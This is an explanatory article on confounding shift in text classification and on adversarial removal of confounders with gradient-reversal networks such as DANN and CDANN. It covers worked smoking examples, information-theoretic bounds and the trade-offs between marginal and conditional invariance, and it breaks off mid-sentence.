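# Adversarial removal of confounders from text classifiers as a defence against confounding shift

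## What is confounding shift?

Text classification sorts pieces of text into fixed categories, such as positive and negative reviews, or hospital notes that do and do not mention drug abuse. A classifier learns the task from examples that people have labelled. In most current classifiers, an encoder, usually a neural network, turns the text into a list of numbers called the representation, written h, and a much smaller layer then computes the label from h. *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (Ding, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), for example, used an encoder that represents a section of a hospital note as only 384 numbers.

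When developers train the encoder for the task, nobody decides in advance what those numbers should record. Ordinary training (formally, empirical risk minimisation) adjusts the network to minimise the average error on the labelled examples. Whatever lowers that error can end up in h, including facts about the author or origin of the text that have nothing to do with what the label means. Adversarial removal is a way of keeping one such fact out. A second network learns to predict the fact from h, while the encoder learns to prevent this. "Adversarial" refers here to the two networks' opposing training goals, not to its more common use for inputs that an attacker has altered to fool a classifier.

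In statistics, a confounder is a variable that influences two things whose relationship is being studied. Ding and colleagues give the example of chronic kidney disease and death. Age raises the risk of both, so a raw comparison of death rates would attribute some of age's effect to the disease. In text classification, the two things are the text, X, and the label, Y, and the confounder is called Z. An author's gender is a typical Z, since it affects word choice and is correlated with the label in many datasets. Z's influence on the label often comes from how the data were collected.

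People who build classifiers have mostly ignored confounders, and they had a decent reason. As Landeiro and Culotta noted in *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias* (2016), a confounder does little harm to prediction as long as its influence stays the same. A classifier that guesses from gender will be right about as often in use as it was in training. The trouble starts when the link changes. Landeiro and Culotta (2018), in *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift*, define confounding shift by two conditions:

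1. A variable Z influences both the text and the label.
2. P(Y|Z), the probability of each label among texts with a given value of Z, differs between training and use.

They also assume, as most later work does, that the developer knows Z for every training text but the finished classifier receives only the text. This is realistic because somebody can establish the gender of a few thousand Twitter users once (Landeiro and Culotta matched first names against US census lists), but not of everyone whose tweets the classifier will process. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) make the same assumption in *DeconDTN-Toolkit* because nobody can identify a change in P(Y|Z) without a record of Z or a proxy for it.

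### The smoking example

Landeiro and Culotta illustrate the problem with a classifier that predicts from a person's tweets whether that person smokes. In their training data 90% of the women and 50% of the men smoke; in use the figure for women drops to 10% and the figure for men stays put. With equal numbers of women and men, that also takes the overall smoking rate from 70% down to 30%, so two things change at once. A slightly altered version keeps them apart. Take 1,000 users, half of them women:

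| | Training | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Women who smoke | 400 | 100 |
| Women who do not smoke | 100 | 400 |
| Men who smoke | 100 | 400 |
| Men who do not smoke | 400 | 100 |
| All smokers | 500 | 500 |

In the training data, 80% of women and 20% of men smoke, and in the data the classifier is used on, these figures are reversed. In both datasets, half the people are women and half the people smoke.

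Now suppose a classifier has learned only to detect gender, and labels every woman a smoker and every man a non-smoker. In training it is right about 400 women and 400 men, an accuracy of 80%. In use it is right about only 100 women and 100 men, an accuracy of 20%, which is worse than random guessing. The population has as many women and as many smokers as before, so nobody could have detected the change from those totals.

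Training can produce such a classifier even though tweets also contain real evidence about smoking. Suppose 70% of smokers and 30% of non-smokers mention cigarettes, whatever their gender. A classifier that uses only this cue is right 70% of the time, both in training and in use, while one that uses only gender is right 80% of the time in training. Adding the cigarette cue to gender doesn't change any predictions. A woman in the training data has odds of 4 to 1 of being a smoker. If she never mentions cigarettes, the odds fall by a factor of 3/7, to about 1.7 to 1, so "smoker" is still the best guess. Likewise, "non-smoker" is still the best guess for a man who mentions cigarettes. The classifier with the fewest training errors therefore predicts from gender alone.

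The cue can outweigh gender once it is right more than 80% of the time by itself. The damage from a confounding shift therefore depends on how well the genuine evidence predicts the label and how easily Z can be predicted from the text. Both factors were favourable when Landeiro and Culotta predicted whether Yelp reviews were positive or negative, with the reviewer's gender as Z. Sentiment was easy to predict (an F1 score of 0.95, where F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1) and gender was hard to predict (0.64). Even a large shift in the link between gender and sentiment had only a weak effect.

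Unlike the gender detector, real classifiers usually blend the two kinds of evidence, and this is visible in a simple model with one weight per word. In another of Landeiro and Culotta's experiments, a classifier learned to tell New Yorkers from Angelenos by their tweets, in a sample where 90% of the New Yorkers were men. It relied heavily on words like "freeway" and "brooklyn", but also gave small weights to "makeup" and "bestie". Some words even got weights with the wrong sign, because they were associated with one city across all users but with the other among men and women separately. The share of such words grew quickly as the sample became more lopsided.

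### Measuring the link and the damage

Ding and colleagues introduced a single number for the strength of the link when both the label and the confounder have two values:

α = P(Y=1|Z=1) / P(Y=1|Z=0)

Let Y=1 stand for smokers and Z=1 for women. In training α is 0.8/0.2 = 4, and in use it is 0.2/0.8 = 1/4. An α of 1 means that smoking is equally common in both groups, so gender doesn't help predict the label. The logarithm of α is easier to work with because a complete reversal only changes its sign. Here log10 α goes from about 0.6 to about −0.6. Such a reversal has become a standard stress test. In *When Prompts Interact*, Sheng, Tan and colleagues (2026) train at α = 0.2 or α = 5 and use performance at exactly 1/α as their measure of severe shift. Tan and colleagues train at log α = −0.6 and test at 0.6, which is the smoking example with the two genders swapped.

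By itself α does not pin down the data. Smoking rates of 80% and 20% give α = 4, but so do rates of 8% and 2%. Experimenters get around this by fixing the overall shares of Y and Z, usually at half each. Then P(Y=1|Z=1) must equal α/(1+α), and α determines the whole table. Landeiro and Culotta's own measure is the correlation between Y and Z in training minus the correlation in use. For the smoking example that is 0.6 − (−0.6) = 1.2. (The match with the digits of log10 α is a coincidence.)

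The other quantity that matters is worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among the four groups of users defined by label and confounder. *Mind the GAP* (2024) illustrates why average accuracy is not enough with a well-known collection of celebrity photographs. The task is to recognise blond hair, and blond men make up 1% of the data, so a classifier could get every blond man wrong and lose only one percentage point of average accuracy.

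The gender detector is 100% accurate on women who smoke and men who do not, and 0% accurate on everyone else, so its worst-group accuracy is zero. A developer who has recorded gender can see this in the training data, before any shift occurs. The cigarette cue is 70% accurate in all four groups. A developer would therefore choose the gender detector based on average training accuracy, but the cue based on worst-group accuracy.

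Papers define groups differently, which can mislead readers. Sheng and colleagues group by the value of Z alone. Grouped this way, the gender detector scores 80% in both groups in training and 20% in both in use. You can roughly tell which definition a paper uses by how its worst-group score changes with α. Changing α alters how many people fall into each of the four combinations, but not how well the classifier handles a given combination, so a worst-group score over all four should hardly move. Tan and colleagues report scores that change almost linearly with log α, which suggests that they also used coarser groups.

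### How it differs from other shifts

Confounding shift is one of many named ways in which the data a model is used on can differ from its training data. Some of the other names sound interchangeable with it, but the problems they describe have different remedies.

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for a given input does not: P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays fixed. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that learns from photographs and then meets cartoons. Label shift is the converse, in which P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays fixed. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, describe a pneumonia outbreak: many more patients have the disease, but the disease looks the same in each of them. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, gives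 formal versions of both definitions along these lines. (A comparison of shifts in Tan and colleagues' paper lists P(Y|X) as the fixed quantity under label shift, which departs from this usage.)

The smoking example is neither covariate shift nor label shift. If a tweet reveals only that its author is female, the probability that she smokes is 80% in training and 20% in use, so P(Y|X) has changed and the covariate-shift assumption fails. Label shift requires the overall smoking rate to change while what smokers write stays the same. Here the rate is the same, but what smokers write has changed because women were 80% of smokers in training and are 20% in use. A correction that only reweights the labels to match a new smoking rate would therefore have no effect.

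A classifier may also be used on data from sources that were absent from its training data. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) call this domain generalisation in *WILDS*, a collection of benchmark datasets. Their examples include training on tissue slides from some hospitals and testing on slides from another. Confounding shift, by contrast, involves no new values of Z. When Z is gender, for example, both women and men appear in the training data and in the data the classifier is later used on.

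Koh and colleagues distinguish domain generalisation from subpopulation shift, in which every source appears in the training data but their proportions change. Whether confounding shift is a subpopulation shift depends on what counts as a subpopulation. If each gender is one, a change in proportions doesn't harm the gender detector. The platform could become 90% female, and the detector would still be right 80% of the time as long as 80% of women and 20% of men still smoked. If the subpopulations are instead the four combinations of gender and smoking, confounding shift is a change in proportions. *Change is Hard* (2023) accordingly lists spurious correlation, in which an attribute goes with the label in training but not in testing, as one basic type of subpopulation shift. Tan and colleagues describe confounding shift as a specific form of spurious correlation that arises because Z is a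 common cause of text and label.

A real case can fit more than one kind of shift. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Healthy older men were hard to recruit, so the startup compared patients' blood with samples from students on a university campus. The two groups were easy to tell apart, but doing so was useless for diagnosing the disease. The book calls this extreme covariate shift. It also meets Landeiro and Culotta's two conditions for confounding shift, with age as Z. Age affects the blood, and the recruitment created an association between age and the label that would be weaker among real patients.

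### Where it comes from

Much of the motivation for recent work comes from hospitals. One institution rarely has enough labelled notes, so researchers pool notes from several. The source of a note, its provenance, can then act as the confounder. The classifier learns features that mark where a note came from and associates them with how common the label was there. Ding and colleagues call this confounding by provenance. When the label rates at the sources later change, the result is confounding shift with the source as Z, which Tan and colleagues call provenance shift.

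The first condition, that the source influences the text, is easy to meet. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, trained a small language model to tell which of two web datasets a passage came from. Both datasets come from the same public web crawl and were cleaned in similar ways. The model was right 88% of the time, while two machine-learning researchers averaged 63% on the same task and guessing would give 50%. With six clearly different sources, including Wikipedia and the code site GitHub, the model reached 98%. When Mansour and Heckel stripped the two similar datasets of line breaks, lists and other formatting, accuracy was still 72%. Deleting letterheads and templates from hospital notes would probably not hide which hospital they came from either.

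The second condition can result from how people select the notes. The Social History Annotation Corpus combines 2,528 notes from the University of Washington with 1,877 from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care patients in Boston. Ding and colleagues found drug abuse in 41.1% of the Washington notes and 19.8% of the Boston ones. They attribute the gap to sampling, not to a real difference in how common drug abuse is at the two places. With Washington as Z=1, α is about 2.1.

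The way the corpus was built makes that plausible. To get enough training examples of rare risk factors, Lybarger, Ostendorf and Yetisgen (2020), in *Annotating Social Determinants of Health Using Active Learning*, used an algorithm to choose most of the training notes, favouring those likely to contain such factors. They picked the test notes at random. According to *The 2022 n2c2/UW Shared Task on Extracting Social Determinants of Health* (2023), the algorithm chose 71% of all training notes and 79% of the Washington ones, which implies about 60% for Boston. The two sites also supplied different kinds of note, with discharge summaries from Boston and mostly emergency and admission notes in the Washington pool.

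If a classifier trained on this corpus were run on every note that Washington produces, drug abuse would be much less common in those notes than in the Washington notes it was trained on, even though neither the doctors' writing nor the patients had changed. Tan and colleagues describe this as a hypothetical deployment and expect the classifier to overestimate drug abuse at that site. *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts* (2023) found that representations from large pretrained models have some inherent robustness to this kind of shift, but with considerable room for improvement.

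Confounding shift can also come from a change in the world. Landeiro and Culotta predicted the party of Canadian members of parliament from their speeches. Whether a member's party is in government affects how the member talks, so it acts as a confounder. The Liberals governed in the 36th Parliament, but the Conservatives governed in the 39th. If a classifier is trained on the 36th and tested on the 39th, all the Liberals in its training data speak as members of the government, and all those in its test data speak as members of the opposition. This is the most extreme version of the smoking example, with 100% and 0% in place of 80% and 20%.

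Confounding shift can also happen more gradually. Landeiro and Culotta also collected 977,000 tweets by members of the US Congress from January 2013 to August 2016, and predicted each member's party with the topic (healthcare or anything else) as Z. They trained on four-week stretches from late 2013 and tested on later ones, with the parties balanced and no member in both sets. The correlation between topic and party drifted on its own by up to 0.4, and as it drifted, the F1 score of an ordinary classifier fell from 0.785 to 0.64. The largest drift was a third of the size of the reversal in the smoking example, and most of the test periods in between showed less.

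## How does an adversary remove a confounder from a text representation?

In the smoking example, ordinary training produced the gender detector because recording gender in h lowered the label error and carried no penalty. Adversarial removal adds a penalty by training a second network, the adversary, to predict Z from h. The encoder's penalty grows as the adversary's predictions improve.

### The three parts and one training step

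Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, built a simple version for tweets. One of their tasks was to predict whether a tweet was positive or negative without the prediction depending on the author's race. Their network had three parts:

- The encoder turned the tweet into h. It was an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word and updates a vector as it goes. The vector after the last word was h.
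- The label classifier computed a probability for each label from h.
- The adversary computed a probability for each value of Z from the same h. It had the same shape as the label classifier, a small network with one hidden layer.

After training, the developer discards the adversary and keeps the encoder and the label classifier, which can classify new text without a record of Z.

In the smoking example, one training step would go like this:

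1. The encoder turns the tweets of, say, 64 users into 64 vectors.
2. From each vector, the label classifier computes the probability that the user smokes, and the adversary computes the probability that the user is a woman.
3. The training program compares these probabilities with the records and computes a loss for each network. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the right answer. With natural logarithms, a p of 0.9 adds about 0.1 and a p of 0.5 adds about 0.7.
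4. Backpropagation, which works backwards through the layers from each loss, computes how fast the loss would change if each weight changed. These rates are the gradients.
5. Every weight changes slightly. The label classifier's weights move to lower the label loss, and the adversary's weights move to lower the adversary's loss. The encoder's weights move to lower the label loss and *raise* the adversary's loss.

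The program then repeats this with the next batch. The adversary adds little training time. When Tan and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a widely used pretrained transformer, a step took 0.59 seconds on average with an adversary and 0.58 without one.

### The objectives and the gradient reversal layer

Write L_Y for the label loss and L_Z for the adversary's loss, and let θ_e, θ_c and θ_a be the weights of the encoder, the label classifier and the adversary. The two competing objectives are:

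- Adversary: choose θ_a to minimise L_Z.
- Encoder and label classifier: choose θ_e and θ_c to minimise L_Y − λL_Z.

The strength λ ≥ 0 controls the trade-off between the two losses. At λ = 0, the adversary has no influence on the encoder, which trains as usual. When λ is positive, L_Z appears in the two objectives with opposite signs, so no choice of weights can optimise both. The goal of training is instead a saddle point, where neither side can improve its objective by changing only its own weights.

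With a learning rate μ, the size of each step, the updates are:

- θ_e ← θ_e − μ(∂L_Y/∂θ_e − λ ∂L_Z/∂θ_e)
- θ_c ← θ_c − μ ∂L_Y/∂θ_c
- θ_a ← θ_a − μ ∂L_Z/∂θ_a

These are ordinary gradient descent updates except for the −λ in the first line, which is awkward to implement because standard software minimises a single loss for the whole network. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) solves this by adding a layer with no weights between the encoder and the adversary. The layer passes h through unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the backward pass. With this gradient reversal layer, the software can minimise L_Y + L_Z over all the weights, and the encoder still receives the reversed gradient from the adversary.

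The gradient reversal layer is a programming device, not a mathematical function, since no function equals its input and also has a derivative of −λ. As a result, the summed loss displayed during training is a poor measure of progress. A rising L_Z could mean that gender is disappearing from h or that the adversary is training badly.

To see what the reversal does, take a single encoder weight that controls how strongly words like "makeup" register in h. Suppose that increasing this weight would lower the label loss at a rate of 0.5 and the adversary's loss at a rate of 0.3, because such words help to predict both smoking and gender in the training data. The net signal to increase the weight is then 0.5 − 0.3λ:

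- At λ = 0 it is 0.5, and the encoder learns the feature at full speed.
- At λ = 1 it is 0.2, so the encoder still learns the feature, but at 40% of the speed.
- At λ = 2 it is −0.1. The weight shrinks, even though the label classifier would benefit from a larger one, and the encoder stops learning the feature.

The break-even point is λ = 5/3 for this step only, because both rates change as the networks change. A weight that responds to mentions of cigarettes might have the same label rate of 0.5 but an adversary rate of only 0.05. At λ = 2 it would keep growing, with a net signal of 0.5 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.4. The method distinguishes the two features only by their rates, and the adversary's rate depends on what the adversary has learned so far. If the adversary has not yet learned to use "makeup", its rate for that word's weight is close to zero, and it does little to stop the encoder from learning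 the word.

### What a perfect adversary would achieve

Suppose now that the adversary is as good as it could possibly be. Hold the encoder fixed and let p(z|h) be the true probability of each value of Z among texts with representation h. Let r(z|h) be the adversary's estimate of it. The adversary's expected cross-entropy splits into two parts:

E[−log r(Z|h)] = H(Z|h) + E[KL(p ‖ r)]

H(Z|h) is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about Z that remains once h is known. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between the true probabilities and the adversary's. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are equal. The best possible adversary therefore outputs the true p(z|h), as *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2017) also proves. This adversary's loss is H(Z|h).

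The mutual information between h and Z, the amount that h reveals about Z, is

I(h;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|h)

The entropy H(Z) depends only on the dataset, so the encoder cannot change it. Raising the perfect adversary's loss therefore lowers the mutual information between h and Z by the same amount. The mutual information is zero only if h and Z are statistically independent, in which case no network can predict Z better with h than without it.

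If the label classifier is perfect too, its loss is H(Y|h). Up to a constant, the encoder then minimises H(Y|h) + λI(h;Z). The smoking example shows how this plays out for three possible representations. (Measured in bits, the uncertainty about an even split is 1.)

| What h records | Uncertainty about smoking | Information about gender |
|---|---|---|
| Gender and whether the user mentions cigarettes | 0.645 | 1 |
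| Only whether the user mentions cigarettes | 0.881 | 0.042 |
| Nothing | 1 | 0 |

The encoder's objective is the middle column plus λ times the right-hand one. When λ is below about 0.25, the best of the three options is to record both facts. Between 0.25 and about 2.8, the best option is to record only the cigarette cue, which is what the developer wants. Above 2.8, it is to record nothing. A real encoder can also record partial or noisy versions of these facts, so the changes would be less abrupt, but in general too small a λ leaves the confounder in place and too large a λ removes the evidence as well. A large λ removes the cigarette cue because the cue reveals a little about gender. Most smokers in the training data are women, so 62% of the women mention cigarettes and only 38% of the men do.

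The derivation makes strong assumptions: the adversary can represent any function of h, it returns to its optimum after every change to the encoder, and the expectations are over the true distribution rather than a finite sample. In practice, the adversary is a small network that often takes only one step for each encoder step. Its loss is then H(Z|h) plus a mismatch term, and the encoder can raise the loss by increasing either. For example, it could re-encode gender in a form from which the current adversary predicts it poorly. The penalty would fall even though h contained just as much information about gender. This is one way a confounder can remain in h when the adversary performs no better than chance.

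Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, make the same point in terms of bounds. An imperfect adversary gives only a lower bound on I(h;Z), and reducing that bound doesn't guarantee that I(h;Z) itself falls. They suggest training the adversary for longer to bring it closer to its optimum, but they mainly propose dropping it and minimising an *upper* bound instead. Their method compresses h while a third network reconstructs the input from h and Z. Because that network receives Z directly, h doesn't need to encode it. They tested this on tables of personal data and on images, but not on text.

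### The origin in domain adaptation

Ganin and Lempitsky used an adversary for domain adaptation rather than to remove a confounder. In domain adaptation, the developer has labelled data from one domain (the source) but only unlabelled data from the domain where the classifier will be used (the target). Their adversary predicted which domain an example came from. An encoder that prevented it from doing so would produce similar representations for both domains, so a classifier trained on the source might also work on the target.

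They worked only with images. In one experiment, the source was handwritten digits on a plain background, and the target was the same kind of digits blended into colour photographs. Accuracy on the target rose from 57% to 81%, compared with 99% for a network trained on labelled target images. In another experiment, the source was again plain handwritten digits but the target was photographs of house numbers, and accuracy did not improve.

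Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, combined this work with a parallel report by Ajakan and others and called the result a domain-adversarial neural network, or DANN. They justified it with a theorem by Ben-David and others. Leaving aside terms for sampling error, it says that a classifier's error on the target is at most the sum of three things:

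- its error on the source
- a measure of how well some classifier could tell the two domains apart
- the lowest combined error that any single classifier could achieve on both domains

A theorem from domain adaptation bounds a classifier's error on the target domain by the sum of its error on the source domain, the divergence between the two domains' representations, and the lowest combined error that any single classifier can achieve on both domains. The adversary estimates the second term, and the encoder is trained to reduce it. The bound is weak if the third term is large, and training can increase that term because it depends on the representation.

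The 2015 paper contains the method's first substantial test on text. Networks trained on Amazon reviews of one kind of product (the source) had to tell favourable reviews (four or five stars) of another kind (the target) from the rest. The products were books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances, which gave twelve source-target pairs. Each network had a single hidden layer and received counts of words and word pairs from 2,000 labelled source reviews. DANN also received 2,000 unlabelled target reviews.

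DANN beat the same network without an adversary on nine of the twelve pairs, tied on one and lost on two. Ganin and colleagues estimated an 87% probability that DANN was the better method. The average gain was small, with accuracy of 76.3% with the adversary and 76.1% without it. When both networks started from the features of a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to restore corrupted inputs, the averages were 81.3% with the adversary and 80.3% without it.

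Ganin and colleagues also trained new linear classifiers to tell the domains apart from the representations, and found that this had become harder. But the autoencoder's features made the domains easier to tell apart than the raw word counts did, and still gave better accuracy on the target domain. So similarity between domains is not the only thing that matters for transfer, even in the setting DANN was designed for.

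### What changes when Z is a confounder

Xie and colleagues describe domain adaptation as a special case of removing a recorded attribute. The same architecture handles the general case with almost no change. In domain adaptation, the label loss covers only the source half of each batch, because the target half is unlabelled. With a confounder, every training text has both a label and a value of Z, so the label loss and the adversary's loss both cover the whole batch.

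A domain-adaptation adversary, however, compares training texts with texts from the population where the classifier will be used, while an adversary against gender compares women's tweets with men's tweets, all from the training data. Training against gender therefore uses no information about how the future population will differ. Z is also harder to obtain than a domain label, because somebody has to establish each author's gender, whereas a text's domain is known from the dataset it came from.

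Ganin and Lempitsky reasoned that, under covariate shift, matching the representations of source and target data would give equal accuracy on both. Confounding shift breaks the covariate shift assumption, so their justification is also weaker for removing confounders.

A confounder is correlated with the label, so the two objectives conflict. Xie and colleagues distinguish two situations. If a network has to recognise faces under varying light, and the light is unrelated to who is in the picture, removing information about the light does not make recognition worse. They call this a win-win equilibrium, and the optimal solution is the same for any positive λ. If Z helps to predict the label in the training data, as gender helps to predict smoking, removing it makes the label loss worse. In this competing equilibrium, λ determines the balance between predicting the label and removing Z. A drop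 in accuracy on data like the training data is therefore expected and does not mean that the method has failed.

Xie and colleagues' encoder received Z as well as x. With that design, the finished classifier would need to be given the gender of everyone it is used on. Elazar and Goldberg's encoder received only the text.

Later work applied the method to several labelled sources, a setting closer to confounding by provenance. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) included DANN in DomainBed, a testbed for training image classifiers on some sources and testing them on a new one. In DomainBed, the adversary predicts which training source an example came from. Tan and colleagues built their text toolkit on DomainBed and kept this adversary, but they test under provenance shift rather than on a new source.

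### Choosing the strength of the reversal

An adversary with random initial weights produces gradients that are mostly noise. Ganin and Lempitsky therefore increased λ gradually during training:

λ = 2/(1 + exp(−10p)) − 1

Here p is the fraction of training completed. The strength starts at 0, reaches 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 by the halfway point. Ganin and colleagues applied the schedule only to the gradient that the adversary passes to the encoder. They did not scale down the adversary's own updates, so it was already fairly accurate by the time its gradient had much effect on the encoder.

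Nobody has found a value of λ that works everywhere. Ganin and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 1 on the Amazon reviews, and their procedure most often selected about 0.3. Elazar and Goldberg used 1 by default and tried values up to 5. Above 5, training became so unstable that accuracy on the main task never rose above chance (50%). As an alternative to a larger λ, they trained several adversaries at once, each with different random starting weights, and added up their losses, so that each might detect a different trace of Z. Tan and colleagues searched from 0.01 to 100. They chose λ = 1 for DANN on all three of their datasets with different sources, and 0.8, 1 and 5.8 for a version that also gives the adversary the label.

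These values are hard to compare, because the best λ depends on the size of the two losses and on how well the adversary is doing. λ also has to be chosen without data from the changed population. Picking the λ with the best average accuracy on held-out training data would defeat the purpose, since the gender detector does well on that data. Ganin and Lempitsky recommend looking for low label error and high adversary error. Tan and colleagues choose by worst-group accuracy on held-out data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing such settings.

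### Alternating updates and the uniform guess

With a gradient reversal layer, the encoder, classifier and adversary all update at the same time. Training can also alternate, with the encoder frozen while the adversary trains and the adversary frozen while the encoder trains. Xie and colleagues note that alternating gives the developer more control over the balance between the two, but they chose simultaneous updates because earlier work had found them easier to optimise. Tan and colleagues' search allowed up to eight adversary steps for each encoder step. The information-theoretic argument supports taking more adversary steps, since the encoder's penalty accurately measures the confounder information in the representation only when the adversary is near its optimum.

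The designer also has to choose which predictions the encoder should push the adversary towards. Gradient reversal trains the encoder to raise the adversary's loss without limit, and the loss is highest when the adversary is confidently wrong. But wrong predictions can still reveal the confounder. If an adversary labels every woman a man and every man a woman, anyone can recover gender perfectly by flipping its answers.

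Two alternatives change the encoder's target. Ganin and Lempitsky considered swapping the labels, so that the encoder lowers the loss that the adversary would have if every value of Z were the opposite one. Kumar, Wintner and colleagues (2019), in *Topics to Avoid*, trained the encoder to make the adversary give every value of Z the same probability. The derivatives of the three losses show how they differ. The table gives the strength with which each one pushes down the adversary's score (its log-odds) for the true value of Z on a single text, when Z has two values and λ is 1:

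| Probability that the adversary gives the true Z | Gradient reversal | Swapped labels | Uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.49 |

Gradient reversal gives the encoder almost no signal when the adversary is confidently right, which is when the encoder most needs one. Training the encoder with swapped labels fixes this, although Ganin and Lempitsky saw no significant improvement from it. Only a uniform target stops updating the encoder when the adversary gives each label equal probability, and reverses the direction of the update when the adversary favours the wrong label.

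Kumar and colleagues moved away from gradient reversal for practical reasons. They were predicting the native language of people writing in English, and wanted the classifier to ignore topic, since a writer who mentions Sweden isn't necessarily Swedish. Their confounder, Z, was the topic proportions of each text rather than a category. They first trained the encoder and label classifier without an adversary. Then they alternated between training an adversary on the frozen encoder and training the encoder to make the adversary's guess uniform across topics.

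On student essays in eleven groups, this procedure reached 61.9% accuracy, about the same as ordinary training. Gradient reversal with λ = 0.2 reached 12.7%, barely above the 9% expected from guessing. We can't tell from this comparison which change mattered, because the procedure also used a growing pool of successive adversaries. Kumar and colleagues say that gradient reversal has worked for simple categories such as binary gender, so its failure here may have a lot to do with their unusual Z.

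### Giving the adversary the label

DANN's adversary receives only h. Defeating it completely makes h statistically independent of Z, a property called marginal invariance. The conditional version, CDANN, is designed to achieve conditional invariance, in which h is independent of Z among texts with the same label. Its adversary must therefore receive the label as well as h.

When the adversary also knows Y, the same derivation gives a lowest possible loss of H(Z|h,Y), so the encoder minimises I(h;Z|Y), the information h adds about Z once the label is known. In the smoking example, the encoder can therefore keep the cigarette cue. Among smokers, 70% of both women and men mention cigarettes, so the cue adds no information about gender.

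Giving the adversary the smoking label also changes its chance-level accuracy. An adversary given this label can predict "woman" for every smoker and "man" for everyone else, and be right 80% of the time without using h. An accuracy of 80% therefore doesn't show that the encoder is still leaking gender.

There are several ways to supply the label to the adversary. According to *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023), the original CDANN has a separate adversary for each class, plus one for all classes together, reweighted to remove differences in class frequency. Tan and colleagues use a single adversary that receives h and a learned vector for the label. In *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning* (2022), h passes through one layer shared by all classes and another specific to its class, and the adversary receives the sum of the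 two outputs.

Separate adversaries are the most flexible, but each learns from only part of the data, which is a problem when a class is rare. A shared adversary can use all the data but has to learn how to interpret h differently for each label. Every version needs the label only during training, because the adversary is discarded before the classifier is used.

### Where the adversary attaches

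The simplest place to attach the adversary to a pretrained transformer is at the output, where it receives the same vector as the label classifier. Tan and colleagues attach it there, by default as a three-layer network 256 units wide, and fine-tune BERT, so the reversed gradient flows back through the whole transformer. If they froze the transformer, the reversed gradient could change the representation only if there were trainable layers between the transformer and the adversary.

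A pretrained transformer may already represent features of Z before fine-tuning begins, in which case adversarial training has to remove them. In Elazar and Goldberg's experiments, the LSTM was trained from scratch, so the adversary could discourage it from learning those features.

The adversary must receive everything that the label classifier receives. In Xie and colleagues' translation experiments, for example, the representation was a sequence of vectors, one for each position in the sentence, so their adversary was an LSTM that processed the entire sequence. An adversary that received only the last vector would not have directly penalised information about the confounder in the others.

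The adversary can also be attached after the label classifier. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (2018) gives it only the classifier's output or, in a conditional version, the output and the true label. This is a weaker requirement than removing Z from h. If h contains no information about Z, neither does any prediction computed from it, but a prediction can be independent of Z while h still fully encodes Z. That may be enough if h is used only for this prediction, but not if somebody later trains another classifier on it.

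## Should the representation be independent of the confounder outright or within each class?

DANN's adversary pushes the representation towards marginal invariance, and CDANN's towards conditional invariance. The difference matters whenever the label and the confounder are correlated in the training data, as they are in the cases the method is designed for. In the smoking example, a perfect classifier would label 80% of the women and 20% of the men in the training data as smokers. Its predictions would depend on gender, so no classifier can be perfect if the encoder completely defeats DANN's adversary.

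### The cost of marginal invariance

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, calculated the minimum loss. They were studying fairness, where marginal invariance of the predictions goes by the name of demographic parity. Let b₁ and b₀ be the base rates, meaning the shares of women and men who smoke. If the predictions are independent of gender, the classifier labels the same share q of each group as smokers. The proof takes two lines:

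1. Each wrong prediction moves a group's predicted share away from its true share by at most one person, so the error rates of the two groups are at least |b₁ − q| and |b₀ − q|.
2. Their sum is at least |b₁ − q| + |q − b₀| ≥ |b₁ − b₀|.

In the smoking example the sum is at least 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so with equal numbers of women and men the average error is at least 30%.

Even a classifier that knew who smokes could do no better if it had to label 250 of the 500 women and 250 of the 500 men as smokers. Since 400 of the women smoke, it would have to label 150 of them as non-smokers. Only 100 of the men smoke, so it would have to label 150 male non-smokers as smokers. That makes 300 errors among 1,000 people.

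A classifier that uses only the cigarette cue does much worse. The cue is more common among women in the training data, so marginal invariance prevents the classifier from using it, and accuracy drops from 70% to 50%.

The loss is smaller when the base rates are closer. In the Social History Annotation Corpus, drug abuse is 21.3 percentage points more common in the Washington notes than in the Boston ones, so a marginally invariant classifier's error rates at the two sites must sum to at least 0.213. Boston supplied about 43% of the notes, so even if all the errors fell there, the classifier would get at least 9% of the whole corpus wrong.

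Adversarial removal is rarely complete, and Zhao and Gordon also cover partial invariance. Their bound then falls by the total variation distance between the two groups' representations, which ranges from 0 to 1. When the groups are equal in size, the accuracy *a* of the best possible adversary is ½ plus half this distance. In the smoking example, the average error is then at least 0.8 − *a*, so if the best possible adversary identifies gender 60% of the time, the classifier must be wrong at least 20% of the time. A perfect classifier needs a representation from which gender can be predicted with at least 80% accuracy, because smoking status alone predicts gender that well.

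Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a similar result for a source domain S and a target domain T:

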